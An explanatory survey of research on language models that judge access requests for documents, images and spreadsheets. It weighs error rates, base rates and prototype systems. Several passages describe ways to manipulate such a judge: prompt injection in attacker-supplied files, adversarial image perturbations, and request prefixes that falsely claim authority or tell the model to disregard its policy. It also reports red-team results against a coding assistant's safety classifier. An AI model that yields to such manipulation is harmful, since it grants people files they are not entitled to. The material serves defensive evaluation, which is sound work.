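# Multimodal language models as judges of access requests for documents, images and spreadsheets

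## What it means to let a model judge an access request

Access control is the part of computer security that decides who may do what with which files. In shared drives, hospital record systems and company wikis, a person asks to open, change or share a file, and software checks the request against a set of rules and grants or refuses it. That software has traditionally relied on labels attached to the person and the file, and much less on the file's contents. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read those contents. Multimodal models accept images as well as text, so an organisation can give one a scanned contract, a screenshot or a workbook and ask whether the person requesting it should have it.

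Most of the vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) calls the requester the "subject" and the protected thing the "object". The subject is usually a person but can be a program acting for one. It asks to perform an operation on the object, such as reading, editing, copying or deleting it. The object's owner sets an access policy that states who may perform which operations and in what circumstances. An access control mechanism receives the request, decides whether to grant it and enforces the decision.

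A model that judges access requests decides only whether to grant them, and other software still opens or withholds the file. The model also doesn't authenticate requesters, which means checking that they are who they claim to be. A thief who logs in with a stolen password can therefore get access even when the model correctly judges what the account's owner is allowed to see.

The simplest policy attaches a list of names to each file. Role-based rules attach privileges to jobs, so a manager can open one set of files and an analyst another, and the mechanism only has to look up the requester's role. This works well until a decision depends on more than the job, as in Hu and colleagues' example of medical records that only staff with recent privacy training may view. A role-based system can handle this by adding a role for "nurse with recent training", but it then needs another role for each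 further combination, and eventually there are too many to manage.

Attribute-based rules avoid this because they can test any recorded fact about the requester, the file or the circumstances of the request, such as the time of day or the requester's location. In the guide's example, all nurse practitioners in the cardiology department may view the medical records of heart patients. A nurse practitioner who joins cardiology next month gets access without anyone editing the rule. Name lists and role-based rules are special cases that test only the requester's identity or role.

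An attribute-based rule needs somebody to have recorded that a given scan is a heart patient's record. According to Hu and colleagues, object attributes come either from the file's creator or from automated scanning tools. A multimodal model could serve as such a tool, extracting attributes such as the file's type and owner for a fixed rule to use in deciding the request. A more ambitious approach is to give the model the policy in prose, the request and the file, and take its yes or no as the decision. Mistakes are easier to trace with attribute extraction, because the wrong attribute is logged and someone can correct it and rerun the rule. Hu and colleagues' guide also allows attributes to carry a measure of confidence that feeds into the decision. The equivalent for a model is deferral, in which the system passes a case to a human when the model's confidence is below a set threshold.

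### Why put a model there at all

Organisations already inspect contents to some extent. Data loss prevention software scans files and messages and blocks those that would carry sensitive data out, typically by looking for words such as "confidential" or for digits in the pattern of a card number. Such rules cannot match anything in a photograph of a whiteboard. A column of nine-digit numbers could hold national identity numbers or part numbers, and the heading, the sheet name or the next column shows which.

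A person can read documents, images and spreadsheets, but having someone open every requested file is expensive, and people are not very good at judging requests. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025), an ETH Zurich study of phone-app permissions, cites earlier findings that access decisions burden users and often turn out badly. There is also evidence from a related task. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of poor judgment. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and, once in each coding session, replaced a permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command.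 The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while an automated classifier refused 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

Anthropic was testing its own product, the testers were not working on their own code, and the experiment tested commands rather than access to files. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the classifier blocked harmless commands in the experiment, which a fair comparison would need. Even so, 13.6% is low enough to make routine human approval a poor gold standard.

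Buck Shlegeris made the economic argument in a more general form in June 2024, in Redwood Research's *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*. He starts from the accepted security principle that users should be able to do everything their job requires and nothing else. Organisations fall short of it because detailed permissions are slow to set up and annoying to work under. His example is SELinux, which allows very fine-grained permissions on Linux but is hardly used outside the military. Companies that use anything of the kind tend to choose AppArmor, which has a reputation for weaker security but is much easier to configure. Nobody wants to write a hundred lines of permissions for one script, run it, find out what the list missed and start again. An AI could do that work quickly, and if its labour is cheap, the main obstacle to fine-grained permissions goes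 away.

In that proposal the AI writes the rules and ordinary software applies them. Judging each request as it arrives is closer to a separate idea in the same essay, which Shlegeris calls monitoring. There, an AI sees every command an employee types, together with its context. It blocks very suspicious commands and alerts a colleague, and it lets mildly suspicious ones through but flags them for later review. Because AI labour is abundant, the AI can check every action, which no human reviewer could do. The drawback is that every decision now depends on the model, so anyone who can manipulate it can influence who gets access.

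Shlegeris himself calls jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to drop its restrictions, "a crucial problem", but he gives some reasons to think it manageable. An insider may have little chance to practise, because the company might catch and fire him at his first attempt, even if his hundredth would have worked. He concedes that a spy can still practise at home on publicly available models. For some jobs, the defender can also keep the attacker's words away from the model altogether. For example, an AI investigating odd network traffic does not need to see any text that the suspicious program controls.

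That last defence mostly fails for files, because the judge has to read the document, which the attacker may have written. Shlegeris was "very unsure" how much his techniques would reduce risk overall, and left as a research question whether the models of 2024 were good enough for them.

### How a file reaches the model

The model never gets the file as its owner sees it. It gets a conversion, and a good deal can happen on the way.

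A language model works on tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words turned into lists of numbers. Images must be converted to the same form. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* describes the steps for PaliGemma 2, a small open model from Google. A separate network, the vision encoder, turns the picture into numerical features. A projection converts those features into the format of text tokens. The software then joins them to the tokens of the user's question, so the language model receives the evidence and the question about it as one sequence.

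How much detail survives depends on how many tokens the picture gets. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets out the numbers for Google's Gemma 3. The encoder divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into squares of 14 by 14, which makes a grid of 64 by 64, or 4,096 patches. Averaging over neighbouring patches shrinks the grid to 16 by 16, and the language model receives 256 tokens. If someone squeezes a whole A4 page into one such image, each token has to stand for a piece of paper about 13 millimetres wide and 19 high, which is roughly four lines of ordinary print. (That is only a rough guide, since the encoder also mixes in information from the rest of the picture.)

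In other models, the number of tokens grows with the size of the picture. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, which has since been used in a prototype access system, also starts from 14-pixel patches. According to *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), a small network then merges each group of four adjacent patches into one token, so a token covers a square of 28 by 28 pixels. Its successor also merges four patches into one and, according to *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), feeds features from several layers of the encoder into the language model to preserve more visual information. Anthropic's developer documentation gives the same 28-pixel square for Claude, so a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels takes up 36 × 36 = 1,296 tokens. Pictures above a model's size limit are shrunk first. This can erase a faint stamp or a line of small print in the corner of a large scan, and an access decision may depend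 entirely on that stamp.

A PDF can store machine-readable text, called its text layer, as well as what the displayed page shows. OpenAI's *File inputs* and Anthropic's *PDF support* describe nearly the same procedure, in which the system extracts the text, makes an image of each page, and gives the model both. The text and image usually agree, but neither description includes a rule for which takes precedence when they differ.

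The length and format of a document also affect what the model receives. In the Claude app, according to Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude*, the model gets text and visual elements from PDFs of up to 100 pages, but only text from those of 101 to 1,000 pages. It gets only the text of Word files and other non-PDF documents, without any embedded pictures. OpenAI also omits embedded images and charts from non-PDF files, and advises developers to convert files to PDF first if the pictures matter. A scanned passport saved as a PDF therefore reaches the model as an image, but the same scan pasted into a Word document may not reach it at all, in which case the model could judge the document harmless without making any error of reasoning.

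Software has to serialise a workbook into a line of text, writing out the cells in order with separators between them. This can put a heading such as "Salary" a long way from the number it explains. OpenAI's system parses up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet, then adds a summary and header information generated by a model. The judge doesn't see any later rows, which can affect the detection of sensitive data, and it reads text that nobody in the organisation wrote. That text can be wrong, for example if the summary describes a payroll sheet as a staff directory.

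Accuracy figures from different experiments therefore reflect both the model and how the files were converted into its input. The same model can do well on page images and badly on text extracted from the same documents, or the reverse.

### The two errors, and a term that covers both

A judge can allow a request that the policy forbids (a false grant) or refuse one that the policy permits (a false denial). For a single file, a false grant is usually worse. But false denials also weaken security, because people who keep being refused look for a way around the check. In Anthropic's data on its coding assistant, 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks entirely.

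Many papers report "false positives" rather than wrongful grants or wrongful denials, and the meaning of the term depends on which outcome the researchers call positive. *Machine Learning in Access Control* (2022), a survey of the field, treats a grant as the positive outcome, so a false positive is a wrongly granted request and a low false-positive rate means tight security.

Research on guard models, which classify the inputs or outputs of other models as safe or unsafe, uses the opposite convention, in which the positive outcome is "unsafe". In *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that covers 18 such models, a high false-positive rate means that a model refuses too much safe content. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) likewise counts a false positive when a guard model flags a harmless input as harmful. On 428 harmless pairs of image and text, built so that the image or the text alone might look unsafe,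 the best guard model in its comparison had a false-positive rate of 42.52%, and Nemotron-Guard-3.5 had 78.27%. These are rates of false alarms, although a reader used to access control would take them for rates of wrongly granted access.

Some papers use both conventions. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models answer database questions only when the user's role permits it. It calls forbidden grants "false-positive permits", but its main scores are precision and recall on refusals, which treat refusal as the positive outcome. One of its tables is hard to reconcile with that. For the longest policies, with GPT-4o-mini checking queries that it had also written, the table gives a recall of 0.974 and a leakage rate of 33%. A recall of 0.974 on refusals would mean that only 2.6% of forbidden queries got through, yet the paper defines leakage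 as the proportion of queries that the model wrongly permitted. Across the six sets of figures for the prompted GPT models, leakage tracks the errors that lower precision, so permits may be the positive class in that table, though this is a guess from the arithmetic. The confusion shows why "false grant" and "false denial" are safer terms, even though every source has to be translated into them.

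### An invented example

The two error rates are of little use without the base rate, the share of all requests that should be refused. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose a firm's staff make 10,000 access requests in a month, and 50 of them are illegitimate, a base rate of 0.5%. The judge refuses 95% of the illegitimate requests and 2% of the legitimate ones.

| | Judge refuses | Judge grants | Total |
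|---|---|---|---|
| Illegitimate requests | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 |
| Legitimate requests | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 246.5 | 9,753.5 | 10,000 |

(The halves are averages over many such months.) Two or three illegitimate requests pass. The judge also makes 199 false denials, so of its 246 or 247 refusals only about 19% are correct. In general, if $b$ is the base rate, $s$ the share of illegitimate requests that the judge refuses and $f$ the share of legitimate requests that it refuses, the proportion of refusals that are correct is

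$$\frac{bs}{bs + (1-b)f} = \frac{0.005 \times 0.95}{0.005 \times 0.95 + 0.995 \times 0.02} \approx 0.19.$$

The result is low because 2% of the many legitimate requests is more than 95% of the few illegitimate ones. Catching more of the illegitimate requests would barely help, since there are at most two or three left to catch. Lowering $f$ would help. For even half of the refusals to be correct, the judge would have to refuse fewer than 0.5% of legitimate requests.

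Overall accuracy hides how often the judge's refusals are wrong. The judge in the example is right about 98% of the time, but a program that granted every request would be right 99.5% of the time and would be useless. Test sets can also mislead if they contain a much larger share of forbidden requests than an office does. Klisura and colleagues, for instance, balanced their fine-tuning data at roughly half denials. On a test set with that balance, 98% of the invented judge's refusals would be correct, compared with 19% in the firm, even though its error rates would be the same.

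The judge is still useful here. One in 200 of all requests is illegitimate, compared with about one in 3,900 of those it grants. If the firm has a person recheck every refusal, that person opens about 250 files a month instead of 10,000. But about four in five of those files are fine, so the reviewer could easily get into the habit of approving them. A reviewer who caught only 13.6% of the bad ones, the rate for Anthropic's testers, would approve about 41 of the 47 or 48 illegitimate requests that the judge had stopped. That rate comes from routine prompts during coding work, so it is probably too pessimistic for files the judge has already flagged. In the same data, users rejected 39% of the plans the assistant asked them to approve, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

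### When the attacker chooses the file

The 95% in the example is an average over whatever illegitimate requests someone collected to test the judge. It applies to the firm only if the illegitimate requests the firm will receive resemble those. Requests from careless or curious employees may well resemble them, but someone trying to get past the judge will look for the kinds of request it misses.

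How much that person can influence the decision depends on what they control. A requester who wants to read a colleague's file normally cannot alter it, and controls only the wording of the request. An employee who wants to send a document out past data loss prevention software can alter her copy first. An applicant who submits a scanned identity card controls the evidence itself, and an outsider who can get a file of his own into the shared drive controls what that file contains.

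Someone who controls the file can manipulate the model in two ways that have no counterpart in ordinary access control. Prompt injection is text placed in material the model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. An adversarial perturbation is a small, calculated change to an image's pixels that alters a model's output while people see the same picture. NVIDIA dates the discovery of such perturbations, in older image classifiers, to 2014. Even without any manipulation of the model, the sensitive part of the file may be somewhere that the conversion drops.

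Suppose that all 50 illegitimate requests now come from someone who has found a kind of file that the judge always accepts. False grants rise from two or three to 50. False denials stay at 199, and every remaining refusal is wrong. Overall accuracy falls from 98.0% to 97.5%, which a firm tracking that figure could easily mistake for noise.

An attacker without such a file can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, 14 attempts would give better than even odds of at least one getting through. Real attempts are not independent, and Shlegeris's point about catching people at the first attempt should apply here, but it assumes that somebody acts on the first refusal. In the invented firm, that refusal appears alongside 199 false ones, and because four in five refusals are wrong, the firm would not fire anyone over one.

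Measured miss rates also depend on who chooses the test cases. Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spend two weeks attacking its coding assistant's classifier with synthetic cases. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for real traffic, because Apollo built the attacks to find failures. In a separate evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against the same assistant with the classifier on. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in a comparable mode of OpenAI's coding tool, the attacks succeeded in 5.83% of attempts.

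Zero in 720 is a strong result, but Trajectory Labs had prepared the attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The test therefore measured transfer, the success of an attack prepared on one model against a different one. An attacker who could work directly on the model that controls access to the files would have an advantage, and the test did not measure that case.

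## Language models deciding requests described in text

In the simplest version of the task, the model sees no file, only a description of who wants what and a policy or somebody's stated preferences, and it answers "allow" or "deny". No evidence can be lost in converting a file, so these tests measure the model's judgment more or less on its own.

### Phone permissions

Friederike Groschupp and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Huawei compared how models and people decide permission requests from smartphone apps in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (November 2025). They recruited participants in the UK and the US and kept 307 after discarding careless or AI-written submissions. Each participant wrote a privacy statement, a short account of how they feel about sharing personal data, and then responded to 52 requests. Participants made 14,682 decisions in total, excluding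 "not sure" and similar answers.

The requests came from a pool of 111 involving 14 popular Android apps. For 84 of them, participants saw only the app and the permission it requested, such as the camera or contacts. The other 27 described a situation, and two of the researchers sorted these by how reasonable the request was. They classed six as essential, such as a request for the microphone when someone presses the call button. Another six were sensitive and should be refused, such as a request for the camera when someone likes an Instagram post. The remaining 15 were discretionary.

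The researchers first tested six general models, which were given no information about the individual user. The models' decisions matched the majority's on 75% (DeepSeek-V3) to 86% (GPT-4.1) of requests. The paper's introduction gives the upper figure as 88%, but its results table supports 86%, and the 88% there is only Grok 3's score on requests without a described situation.

Agreement with the majority is an odd standard for a security decision, since the majority can be wrong. For two of the six sensitive requests, most participants granted access. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 refused all six, so they agreed with the majority on only 67% of them. Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 each refused three. Six requests are too few to rank the models, but they show that a plausible excuse can lead some models to grant a sensitive request.

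People also disagree with each other, so no single set of answers could have suited everyone. The general models' agreement with individual users ranged from 27% to 91%. The researchers therefore reran two of the models with each user's privacy statement.

| | GPT-4o, general | GPT-4o, personalised | Mistral Medium 3, general | Mistral Medium 3, personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the user's own decision | 66.5% | 70.4% | 67.4% | 69.9% |
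| Model allowed, user denied (share of all decisions) | 16.4% | 10.4% | 10.1% | 6.4% |
| Model allowed a sensitive request that the researchers held should be refused, whatever the user chose (share of decisions on sensitive requests) | 16.5% | 13.5% | 15.0% | 24.3% |

The average gain in agreement was small, but false grants, where the model allowed a request the user had denied, fell by more than a third. The second row understates the remaining problem because it gives false grants as a share of all decisions. Users denied about 56% of requests, so personalised GPT-4o still granted roughly 19% of the requests they had denied. It also refused about 43% of those they had allowed, partly because its instructions told it to err on the side of caution when unsure.

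The effect of personalisation varied widely between users. Agreement rose by as much as 55 percentage points for some, and a few reached 100%, but it dropped by up to 33 points for others, and the lowest score for any user fell to 17%. It rose most for people who had strong views and acted on them. The users whose agreement dropped included people who described themselves as relaxed about permissions but refused most requests, or the reverse. Longer statements helped a little (a correlation of 0.18).

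Mistral's figures in the last row of the table got worse with personalisation. Some users had written that they grant apps whatever they ask for, so the personalised model granted requests that the general model had refused. The same could happen in a company that let each document's owner describe in prose who may see it, since the model would apply careless descriptions too.

Groschupp and colleagues also showed participants some of the personalised model's decisions, along with its reasons, and collected feedback on 1,446 of them. In 611 cases, the model and the user had disagreed on whether to allow the request. After reading the explanation, users sided with the model in 49% of these cases and kept their original decision in 42%. They accepted 60% of the model's refusals of requests they had allowed, but only 27% of its approvals of requests they had denied.

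The researchers use this feedback to estimate how often the model was right. On the requests with no described situation, personalised GPT-4o agreed with users 71.0% of the time, and users preferred its answer in 54.9% of the disagreements they reviewed. Counting those preferred answers as correct gives 71.0 + 0.549 × 29.0 = 86.9%. This estimate is probably too high. It extrapolates from 195 reviewed disagreements, and users read an argument for the model's choice but not for their own, so some of the 54.9% may reflect persuasion. Still, users mostly rejected the model's looser decisions, which they would have accepted if they had simply deferred to a fluent explanation.

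### Deferral by token probability

A judge that is right 70% of the time might still be useful if the operator could identify the cases it was likely to get wrong. One way to estimate this is to use the probabilities that a language model computes for every candidate token before writing the next one. If the model gives "deny" 0.97 and "allow" 0.03, software can record a confidence of 97%. The operator then sets a confidence threshold for each answer, below which the request is deferred, and will usually want a higher threshold for "allow".

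With thresholds of 100% for "allow" and 50% for "deny", personalised GPT-4o decided 64.3% of cases by itself. It never allowed a request that the user had denied, so the researchers report no security-relevant errors. However, its accuracy on those cases was only 70.4%, and in 29.4% of them it refused a request that the user had allowed.

The other published figures suggest that the personalised model made no false grants at the chosen setting because it granted almost no requests. Without thresholds, it denied about 64% of requests, made up of about 45% that the user also denied and 19% that the user allowed. It decided almost exactly the same share at the chosen setting. A 50% threshold accepts nearly every denial, while a 100% threshold rejects nearly every grant. In effect, the system issued the model's denials automatically and asked the user about everything else.

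That might still be useful on a phone, where it would remove almost two thirds of the prompts. In an office, roughly one request in five would be wrongly refused without a human looking at it. Other thresholds would let the model grant more requests but would also produce some false grants.

Deferral also requires informative confidence scores. GPT-4o's confidence rose with the size of the majority among participants (a correlation of 0.51), so it was a fair guide to which requests people found contentious. GPT-4.1 matched the majority more often, but its confidence averaged 96.7% and had no significant relation to the vote. The researchers could not get token probabilities for GPT-5. An organisation that wants deferral may therefore have to choose a model with more informative confidence scores over one that makes better decisions.

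All these results assume honest requesters. Groschupp and colleagues allow for apps that ask for more than they need, as real apps do, but assume that no app tries to trick the model. Their proposed design may give the model screenshots and the app's store description, whose content the app's developer controls in both cases. They mention prompt injection through either source but leave it out of scope. In the experiment, the models received written descriptions of the screenshots, so the study did not test how well they read images or resist hostile text.

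### Tests built on workplace roles

Errors are easier to count in an organisation than on a personal phone. A phone's owner can decide whatever she likes about her own contacts, but a decision in an organisation can be plainly wrong because somebody else sets the policy.

In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025), Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues invented two company structures with 20 roles each, in which senior roles inherit the permissions of those below them. They fine-tuned (further trained) small open models on examples to read a role and a request and answer true or false. The requests were questions and instructions for an office assistant, so the test measured permission to get an answer rather than to open a file.

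On requests that GPT-4.1 mini had written for these companies, Google's Gemma 3 4B reached 88.5% accuracy. It refused only 2.2% of permitted requests but granted 27.5% of forbidden ones. Accuracy obscures this difference because it pools the two groups, and it varies with the share of each in the test. The researchers describe their test sets as half permitted and half forbidden, but the three figures are consistent only if about 63% of requests were permitted. With the same error rates, accuracy would be 85% on an even split and almost 98% if only 0.5% of requests were forbidden, as at the invented firm.

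The false-grant rate also had a standard deviation of 26 percentage points across the two company structures and three training runs on each. Repeating the procedure could plausibly produce a judge that almost never grants a forbidden request or one that grants half of them.

Gemma refused 99.8% of forbidden requests from roles that did not exist in the company, which ordinary software would also catch. It refused only 72.5% of requests from real employees for something reserved for another role. The lower rate is worrying because an office mostly needs the judge for this second kind of request.

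Almheiri and colleagues included some hostile requesters, who controlled only the wording of the request. They prefixed forbidden requests with false claims of authority or orders to disregard the policy. Llama 3.2 3B refused 70% of these requests, and 87% after training on similar examples. The test prompts came from the same process as the training prompts, so the improvement may not carry over to attackers who word their requests differently.

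Models also do worse with longer rules. In the database test by Klisura and colleagues, each policy lists permissions for particular tables and columns, and an ordinary program works out the correct answer. They compared a single model that both judged the question and wrote the database query with a pair, in which one model wrote the query and a second checked it against the policy. Without worked examples in the prompt, using the pair raised GPT-4o-mini's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.80 to 0.88 on the first of two datasets. The score rose from 0.70 to 0.85 on the second, which has more complex databases and longer policies.

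With the checking model in place, the reported share of wrongly permitted queries rose from 5.5% for policies averaging 2,700 characters to 17.3% at about 8,000 and the 33% already mentioned at 22,700, which is still only about eight printed pages. The doubts about that table apply here too, so the trend is more reliable than the exact numbers. A fine-tuned Mistral 7B went from 8% to 40% over the same range.

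Fine-tuning also transferred poorly between datasets. The same Mistral model scored 0.93 on new questions from the dataset it had trained on and 0.66 on the other one. Small models sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then produced the forbidden query. A separate program that acts only on the verdict would block that query, but a chatbot that displays the whole reply would show it to the user.

Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar (2025), in *ACCESS DENIED INC*, tested a chatbot whose prompt already contains the personnel record that the user asks about, five other employees' records and the rules on who may see what. They counted leaks, wrongful refusals and replies with invented data separately, which is more informative than a single accuracy figure. They found large differences between models and poor enforcement even on these tidy tables. They concede that a conventional database could protect such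 tables by itself. They expect worse results on unstructured documents, which seems right, since a document may mix public and restricted facts in one paragraph.

### How a model gets to 98%

Two other tests report accuracy of about 98%, much better than anything above, and both trained and tested their models on synthetic data.

Hemken, Koneru and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Large Language Model Keep My Secrets?*, used GPT-4o-mini to write emails asking for confidential company information, based on real messages in the Enron archive, a public collection of the failed energy company's email. The model also wrote a rule for each request and labelled the request as allowed or denied. The researchers checked 300 of the emails by hand for testing and used another 1,564 for training. They then varied whether the judge received no rule, only the relevant rule or the entire rulebook.

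GPT-4o-mini, given two worked examples, scored 85% with no rule, 90% with the right rule and 85% with the whole rulebook. It scored only 61% or 71%, depending on the search method, when given the ten rules that an automatic search ranked as the best match for the request. Real policies are usually rulebooks, so a model must first find the rule that applies, which may be harder than applying it.

Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on the training emails, scored 98% with the right rule and 96% with no rule. Students scored 79% with the rule and 56% without it. Hemken and colleagues concluded from the student results that the version without rules has no real correct answer. If so, a model that scores 96% on it must be using something other than who is entitled to what. One likely cue is the emails' phrasing. In the paper's sample email, which is labeled "denied", the sender says he knows the information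 is restricted to other departments, something people seeking documents they shouldn't have rarely admit in writing.

The researchers note that the emails are repetitive in structure and warn that a model can score too well on data it generated itself. They also excluded forged identities and attempts to trick the judge. The 98% result therefore shows that a small model can learn the patterns of one email generator, but it is unclear how much the model learned about confidentiality.

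*LLMAC* (Zisad, 2026) reports that a fine-tuned Mistral 7B decided access requests for a university homework system with 98.5% accuracy. The system has seven policies, one of which forbids anyone from grading a piece of work until it has two reviews. A program generated 10,000 requests and used the policies to compute the correct answer to each. The model was fine-tuned on a tenth of this data. In the same comparison, conventional attribute-based control reached 58.5% and role-based control 14.5%.

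Those baselines are suspiciously weak. The role-based system got every grading request wrong, which is worse than random guessing. The program that computed the labels is itself a rule-based access system, so it scores 100% by construction. The experiment therefore shows that a model can imitate seven short rules with few mistakes when someone has already written them as code, but not that the model has an advantage over code. Showing that would require a case where the rules or the facts exist only in prose or pictures. Zisad gives no false-grant rate and leaves prompt injection to future work.

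In both experiments, synthetic policies make a trained model look better than it is because the training and test cases come from the same generator. Every rule is complete, every request falls clearly under one rule, and the generator's recurring phrasing appears in both sets. Real policies contradict each other and have unwritten exceptions. The drop from 0.93 to 0.66 in the database test is probably a better guide to how a fine-tuned judge would perform at an unfamiliar organisation, although even that test used unambiguous policies.

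### Tests from 2026

One remedy is to build test cases in pairs. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (October 2026) keeps the operation the same and changes only the permission, to test whether the safeguards around AI agents respond to the difference. A judge that relies on suspicious phrasing cannot do well on such pairs, because the phrasing doesn't indicate which request is permitted.

*Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) suggests that models do not learn to respect permissions from ordinary training. On all five of its datasets, both the base models and versions fine-tuned in the usual way refused almost no unauthorised requests. The paper's proposed method trains authorisation into the model explicitly. The low refusal rates are compatible with the much better results for phone permissions, where the prompt gave the model the job of granting or denying requests. An assistant whose main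 job is to answer questions may need explicit authorisation training or a separate judge.

Most of the models in this section are small or date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones should handle long policies better, but it is less clear that they would fix the other problems. GPT-5 matched the majority of phone users less often than GPT-4.1 did (78% against 86%), and a more capable model still needs to be told which exceptions a company makes.

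*Generation, Not Selection* (2026) uses the model to propose general rules from a log of past grants and denials. Ordinary software can then apply the rules, so the model doesn't decide individual requests. In five runs on a synthetic IT department with nine known rules, the model's rules granted 0% to 0.8% of held-out forbidden requests. FCA, a competing way of extracting rules from the log, granted 3.3% to 7.5%. By the paper's measure, the model recovered all nine rules in three runs and seven in the other two. In the one error the paper describes in detail, nothing in the log distinguished the true rule from a broader one, and the broader rule granted one forbidden request. An administrator can read such a rule and narrow it before anyone uses it.

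## Prototype systems that grant access from a document's text and images

The tests so far gave the model a written description of a request. *A Database-Independent LLM Framework for Real-Time Authorization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a paper by Yesil, Gultekin and colleagues, describes a prototype that works from actual files. They presented it at a workshop of the AAAI 2026 conference on artificial intelligence. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a document collection for passages relevant to a user's question, and a language model writes an answer from them. The prototype checks each document before using it, because an answer should not reveal a file's contents to someone who isn't allowed to open the file.

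### How the poster system decides

The files are PDF posters about research projects. Before anyone asks a question, the software builds three stores. The first holds the posters' text, cut into passages and indexed by meaning. The second records what the text indicates about which organisation owns each poster and how sensitive the poster is. For the third, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large version of Alibaba's multimodal model, identifies the owner and sensitivity from logos and badges in the images.

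For each question, the software retrieves the five passages closest to it in meaning and identifies the posters they come from. It infers the requester's organisation from their email domain. A text-only model, Qwen2.5-72B, then receives that organisation and each poster's recorded owner and security level, and judges whether the requester may see the poster. The same model writes the answer from the approved material.

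The multimodal model therefore only extracts attributes, and a second model that receives no images makes the access decision. Yesil and colleagues argue that the second model's reasoning helps with complicated cases, such as a poster with several owners, but they don't compare it with a simple rule that checks whether two names match.

The deciding model also has to fill some gaps in the policy. The four security levels are public, private, confidential and copyright. The system has the requester's employer but not their clearance, so it has no basis for deciding which KU Leuven staff may read a confidential KU Leuven poster. "Copyright" isn't really an access level, since a copyrighted poster can be displayed publicly.

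An email domain also only roughly indicates a person's affiliations. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with both the University of Antwerp and Flanders Make, a research centre whose posters are in the collection, but they list only University of Antwerp email addresses. A strict domain match would treat them as outsiders at Flanders Make.

### What the 93% counts

Yesil and colleagues tested the prototype on 167 posters from six Belgian organisations. They report 92% accuracy for text, 78% for images and 93% for the two combined. They call these figures the accuracy of "access control decisions", but their description of the method suggests that the figures measure only the share of posters whose attributes the system recorded correctly. They labelled each poster by hand with its security level and the organisations allowed to see it, then compared the system's stored records with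 those labels. They report no set of permitted and forbidden requests, and so no rate of false grants or false denials.

If all three figures cover all 167 posters, adding the images helped very little. The text module got 153 or 154 posters right and the combination got 155 or 156, a gain of one to three.

It isn't clear whether the text and image figures cover all the posters. Some posters showed their security level only in a badge, which the text module could not read. If the researchers scored that module on every poster, at most 14 posters were of this kind, unless the module guessed some of them correctly. If they scored it only on posters with a written level, the text and image figures cover different sets of posters and are hard to compare. The paper doesn't give the number of each kind. The 78% for images may likewise include posters with no logo or badge to read.

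The posters are also unevenly divided among their owners. KU Leuven owns 86, so a program that always answered "KU Leuven" would name the right owner 51% of the time. The University of Hasselt owns only five, too few to show whether the system can recognise its logo.

The paper also does not explain what happens when the text and the image disagree. A system that grants access only when both support it will make fewer false grants and more false denials than one that needs support from only one of them, but the two systems could have the same accuracy.

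### What a logo proves

The posters were public, and the researchers added security markings by writing classifications into the text and pasting logos and badges onto the pages. The logos were meant to identify each poster's owner, so in this test a correctly read logo was good evidence of ownership.

A logo on a research poster may belong to the poster's owner, a partner, a funder or the conference where it was presented. A model can recognise every logo and still fail to identify the owner. Even the owner's logo doesn't show who may read the poster, because owners share some files widely and restrict others to a few staff.

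A "confidential" badge is better evidence because it at least concerns how people should handle the file. But it doesn't name anyone who is entitled to see it, and a missing badge may only mean that someone forgot to add one. Anyone who can edit the file can paste in a logo or delete a badge, so these marks are weakest as evidence when the requester supplied the file.

### A correct rule with a wrong attribute

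Suppose the system used a fixed rule instead of a second model, and granted access if the poster is public or the requester's organisation owns it. A researcher at VUB, the Dutch-speaking university in Brussels, asks a question, and the best passage comes from a confidential KU Leuven poster. VUB was a partner in the project, so its logo is at the top of the page, and the multimodal model records VUB as the owner.

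The software takes "VUB" from the researcher's email address, finds "VUB" in the owner field and grants access. This is a false grant, even though the software applied the rule correctly. The table shows the same rule's results for other records of this poster.

| Recorded owner and level | Requester from KU Leuven | Requester from VUB | Requester from Ghent |
|---|---|---|---|
| KU Leuven, confidential (correct) | Grant | Refuse | Refuse |
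| VUB, confidential | False denial | False grant | Refuse |
| KU Leuven, public | Grant | False grant | False grant |

Recording the wrong owner for a poster leads to wrong decisions for two of the six organisations, while recording a confidential poster as public does so for five. If all the posters were confidential and every organisation asked equally often, errors in 7% of the records would make about 2% of decisions wrong if the owner was misrecorded, and about 6% if the posters were recorded as public. This is another reason not to read 93% as the share of correct access decisions.

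With a fixed rule, everyone at VUB gets access to the poster until somebody notices that the recorded owner is wrong. Correcting the owner once fixes every later decision about that poster.

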